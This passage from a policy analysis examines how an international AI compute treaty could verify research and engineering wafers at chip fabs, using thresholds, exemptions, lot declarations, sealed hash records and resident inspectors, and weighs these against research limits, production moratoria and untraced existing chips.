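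| Allowance of 1 per cent of starts | 400 | 11,200 | A correct count of wafers |
| Declaration | None | None if the records are true; 700 for each false lot | Checks on records and chips |

### How the threshold changes the answer

The next table applies the 1 per cent allowance to different treaty limits, using 28 good H100 dies per wafer.

| Treaty's limit in H100-equivalents | H100 wafers needed | Time to reach it under the allowance | Rule that would fit |
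|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,570 | 9 months | A smaller, cumulative cap shared by all fabs |
| 10,000 | 357 | 27 days | A very small cap, with declaration of lots that carry AI dies |
| 1,000 | 36 | 3 days | Declaration, with a check on every lot that carries AI dies |
| 16 | Under 1 | Under a day | Tracking of every large working die |

Some proposals focus on the top of this range or above it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) focuses on training runs above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft agreement's limit. It proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity, with a chain of custody and random audits. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, the 700 H100s from a single stray lot would need about four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, so one lot would matter little. The 11,200 H100s from one month's allowance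 would need only three and a half months, so even a treaty that ignored single lots would need some limit on their total.

Fab accounting becomes less useful when the clusters of concern are very small. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A third of a wafer would supply one such cluster. A fab could still number and track each new die, but this would do nothing about the many small clusters that already exist.

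The limit may also change after the treaty begins. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the inspectorate could immediately change the permitted cluster size for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might later fall to 8. Rules for research wafers should therefore refer to the treaty's current limit, since a fixed number of wafers would need renegotiating each time the limit changed.

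### A mixed rule for a low limit

A treaty with a limit as low as 16 could combine exemptions with declarations. No one is known to advocate the combination below, and its numbers are illustrative.

Partial-flow wafers could be exempt from die tracking while they stay unfinished. The fab would still include them in its wafer account and record how far each had been processed. The exemption would end if a wafer went back onto the line towards completion, left the site or received its last transistor layer, since another plant could then add the wiring. If two-thirds of the model fab's 240 engineering lots stop partway, inspectors could limit their work on about 160 of them to occasional checks that the wafers are unfinished.

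A small design made in small numbers could also be exempt if all its copies together come to no more than five H100-equivalents. On the H100's process generation, that is about 4,000 mm² of silicon, or roughly 250 copies of a student design 4 mm on a side. At Rubin's density, it is about 950 mm², or 60 copies. The count would have to include every copy on every wafer ever printed with those masks, including copies nobody ordered. Four exempt orders could total 20 H100-equivalents, so the foundry would also have to combine orders with the same owner or the same layout when counting.

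That leaves about 80 full-flow lots a month. Many would carry chips that have nothing to do with AI, and inspectors could clear the mask set for each of those chips once. Later lots with the same masks would need only a short entry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* already lists the most advanced masks among the components a treaty body should register, and a mask register would make these lots much easier to check.

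All other full-flow lots with large dies would need a full declaration. "Large" could mean 100 mm² or more, since a few hundred chiplets of that size can equal the total die area of more than 16 H100s. Smaller dies would also need one if they filled whole wafers and inspectors had not cleared the masks, because otherwise a designer could avoid the declaration by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies. If ten of the 80 lots carried AI dies, the fab would have to track up to 7,000 good dies a month.

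Once a pilot line's working AI dies reached 1,000 H100-equivalents in any twelve months, inspectors would treat the whole line as a production fab, with permanent checks at its gates, and its AI chips would count towards any production cap. If each good die counted as one H100, a new process with one good die per wafer would reach this level after 1,000 wafers, and a mature process after 36 wafers. Rapidus's planned 6,000 wafers a month would pass it in the first month even at one good die per wafer, if they all carried H100-size AI dies. Production-fab status should be permanent, because otherwise an owner could pause the line and restart it as a pilot.

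### What a declaration would record

The fab would file an entry when the lot starts, using mostly its existing records. It would add any changes to the entry and keep it open until the fab has accounted for every wafer and sample.

| Item | What the fab records | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, the treatments, the number of samples needed and who approved the lot | Compare the plan with the test results |
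| Route | The planned steps and every later change, with its date | See when an unfinished wafer could become chips |
| Mask set | Its register number, the die size and the dies per wafer | Work out the largest possible number of chips |
| Wafer count | Each wafer's own number and where it came from | Find wafers that another plant started or that the fab reused |
| Splits and merges | Which wafers moved, including those taken out briefly for a test | Follow a wafer from one lot to another |
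| Fate of each wafer | Finished, on hold, cut up, scrapped or sent away, and its location | Look at the wafer or its remains |
| Fate of each sample | On test, used up, stored, sent to a named recipient or destroyed | Find surplus accelerators |

Several people should sign the entry for a research lot. Scher suggests that five or more employees in different divisions regularly state that no forbidden research is going on, though he thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The process engineer, the test engineer and the planner could each sign for the part of the lot they know about, so that a false entry would need at least three accomplices.

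The declaration also has to avoid counting the same die twice. In a hypothetical example from the Semiconductor Industry Association, wafers and dies pass through several countries for processing and packaging, and each country counts their computing power again, so the records show the equivalent of 171 H100s instead of 57. Each die counts only once if it keeps one identity and the receiving plant's entry closes the sender's.

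A lot would have to become product when any of these things happened:

- The company sold one of its chips, or a recipient used one for ordinary work instead of testing.
- The company had already qualified the chip, and the lot was not testing a change.
- The fab had run two full-flow lots with the same masks and recipe, and no test plan explained a third.
- The line had passed the limit for pilot lines.

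Reclassification would cover the whole lot, including wafers on hold, and the fab would keep the earlier record. The chips would then count towards any production cap. A company that reported the change within a few days should face no penalty, because otherwise a team whose experiment went unexpectedly well would have a reason to keep quiet. Chips that were still samples could also fall under the rules for clusters. Under the draft agreement, a customer's test rack of three dozen H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

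### Trade secrets and customers' designs

Chipmakers have good reasons to keep strangers out of their fabs. *A Fly on the Wall* (2024), a paper on eavesdropping through pressure sensors, reports that contamination incidents at Samsung and TSMC have cost more than $1 billion in total, and mentions an attempt to steal TSMC's trade secrets. A chipmaker could reasonably fear that instruments installed by an inspectorate would also be used to steal secrets. Wasil and colleagues call fab inspections invasive and a threat to intellectual property, and add that inspectors without highly specialised knowledge may miss violations. The best inspectors would therefore be former chip engineers, who are also best able to recognise a useful secret.

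Sealed records could protect much of this information. The fab would write the full record of a lot, add a long random number and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It would keep the file and send the inspectorate only the fingerprint. If a question came up months later, the fab would show inspectors the file, and they would recalculate the fingerprint, which would differ if even one letter had changed. The random number stops an outsider from guessing likely records and testing each one against the fingerprint. Scher suggests a related system for AI companies, with a signed ledger of their software code for later audit.

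A seal proves that nobody has changed the record since the fab sent the fingerprint, but not that the record was true. It would stop a fab from inventing an experiment after inspectors asked about a lot. But a fab that planned the lie could seal a false record, so inspectors would still have to look at wafers and chips.

Some details, such as recipe settings, could stay sealed for years, because they lose commercial value as a process ages and inspectors rarely need them immediately. Inspectors need wafer counts, mask sets and the names of recipients promptly, because 700 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 17 days.

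Inspectors need to see some layouts. A foundry could show them a mask layout on the terms the draft agreement sets for AI training data, under which the inspectorate's staff examine the data under supervision, every access is logged, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. Alternatively, software could examine the layout and report only whether it contains large circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher proposes this kind of automatic review for AI companies' code, but warns that outsiders would have to confirm that it runs every time and that nobody has tricked it. For an exempt design on a shuttle run, inspectors would normally need to know only the owner, the area and the number of copies.

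Resident inspectors could read records on site, so fewer secrets would leave the building. American nuclear power plants each have two resident inspectors, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring data centres. If 20 fabs each needed two inspectors on duty day and night, and each post took five people to staff, the treaty would need about 200 inspectors. They could work mainly at the gates, the test area and the scrap store, and seldom enter the cleanroom. Scher considers records disclosed on request easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence.

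Some governments would want special treatment for sensitive fabs. The draft agreement lets sensitive data centres rely more on automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Giving sensitive fabs the same terms would be risky, because a government with a covert accelerator project would probably put it in one of them.

Supervised destruction of leftover dies is easier to reconcile with secrecy, since a foundry has its own reasons to destroy spare copies of customers' designs. It could keep the dies in a sealed container and crush them at the inspector's next visit. Requiring the draft agreement's destruction certificates for every student chip on a shuttle wafer would create a lot of paperwork to account for very little computing power, so dies under the small-design exemption should not need them. Engineers who need to cut up a die could do so at any time if they kept the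 pieces.

### Delay, cost and changing plans

An engineer tracing a defect can't wait for an inspectorate to approve every lot. The draft agreement would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval before anyone moves AI chips. If the notice period applied to samples, moving them to a laboratory could take longer than the roughly 10 days it took to make them in Chung and Huang's simulated fab.

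Requiring notice of a new lot would be better than requiring permission. The fab could start at once, and the software would file the entry automatically. Inspectors could do most of their checking in the ten weeks or so it takes to turn a finished wafer into a working accelerator. The inspectorate could also approve test laboratories in advance and let fabs send them samples on the day the samples are ready, with a report afterwards.

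Plans also change daily, particularly at research lines like CEA-Leti's, so a rule that held a fab to its original plan would fail. No one in the treaty debate is known to have raised this objection. The declaration should record what the fab does rather than what it planned. Engineers could change a route at any time if they logged the change before the next step, and only an unlogged change would be a violation. A fab could abuse this freedom to turn an unfinished experiment into a lot of accelerators, but the logged change would end the partial-flow exemption while the wafers were still in the fab.

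Universities and start-ups have fewer people to fill in forms than large companies, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that even large companies would have to keep unnecessary records of transfers between their own subsidiaries. On a shuttle run, the foundry or broker already knows each design's area and number of copies, so it could file one return for everyone, and a university class would have nothing to file. A start-up with a large AI chip would get no such relief, because its prototype lot could hold as much computing power as one of Nvidia's. The treaty could at least pay for the inspections, since under the draft agreement the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, fund the inspectorate.

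The amount of inspection needed also depends on the number of fabs. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentrated chip supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, partly because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor. It recommends allowing chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to accept future verification. Each new research line with advanced lithography would add a plant to inspect, even if it sold no chips.

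### Limiting research or production instead

The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the problem of research wafers by stopping or closely monitoring pilot lines for new AI chips and by slowing the rise in computing power per wafer. That rise cut the number of wafers needed for a given violation by about three-quarters between the H100 and Rubin.

Fabs would still have to declare engineering lots of old, permitted accelerators. The restrictions would also be hard to confine to AI, because phone and car chips use many of the same processes.

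*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a more drastic plan, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Supporters can argue that this is simpler to verify, since an idle fab has no research wafers to account for. The paper rates the technology for verifiably shutting down a fab as ready, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant is idle. It rates fab inspections one grade lower, as needing significant effort.

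But advanced fabs also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. If they stayed open for those, an exempt engineering lot would be an obvious place to make accelerators, and the moratorium would make each accelerator more valuable. Scher and colleagues treat a production ban as a fallback if tracking proves infeasible. They say it would mean giving up useful AI chips and would still require some monitoring to confirm that open fabs were not making AI chips.

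### Is fab accounting worth the intrusion?

No published source seems to argue outright that research wafers aren't worth accounting for, though several drawbacks of doing so are well known. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint can expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are more optimistic about tracking new chips, assess only its technical feasibility. They leave out the legal and commercial difficulties and governments' reluctance to admit inspectors, which are the main objections to accounting inside a fab.

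The best reason for doubt may be the number of chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier AI chips have no known owner. They use an estimate of 20.2 million worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. A government that wanted 700 accelerators could hide some of these untraced chips more easily than it could fake an engineering lot, so inspectors who spent their time on etch experiments might be looking in the wrong place.

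This argument is strongest at the start of a treaty and weakens over time. The draft agreement gives governments 120 days to gather existing clusters into declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years. If the search for old chips went well, research wafers would become one of the few remaining sources of undeclared accelerators. Even if some chips stayed hidden, they would wear out and their owners would need replacements.

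A treaty could therefore assign most of its inspectors to existing chips at first and add fab inspections later. Fabs would still have to record individual wafers, masks and samples from the first day, even if those records stayed sealed for years, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.
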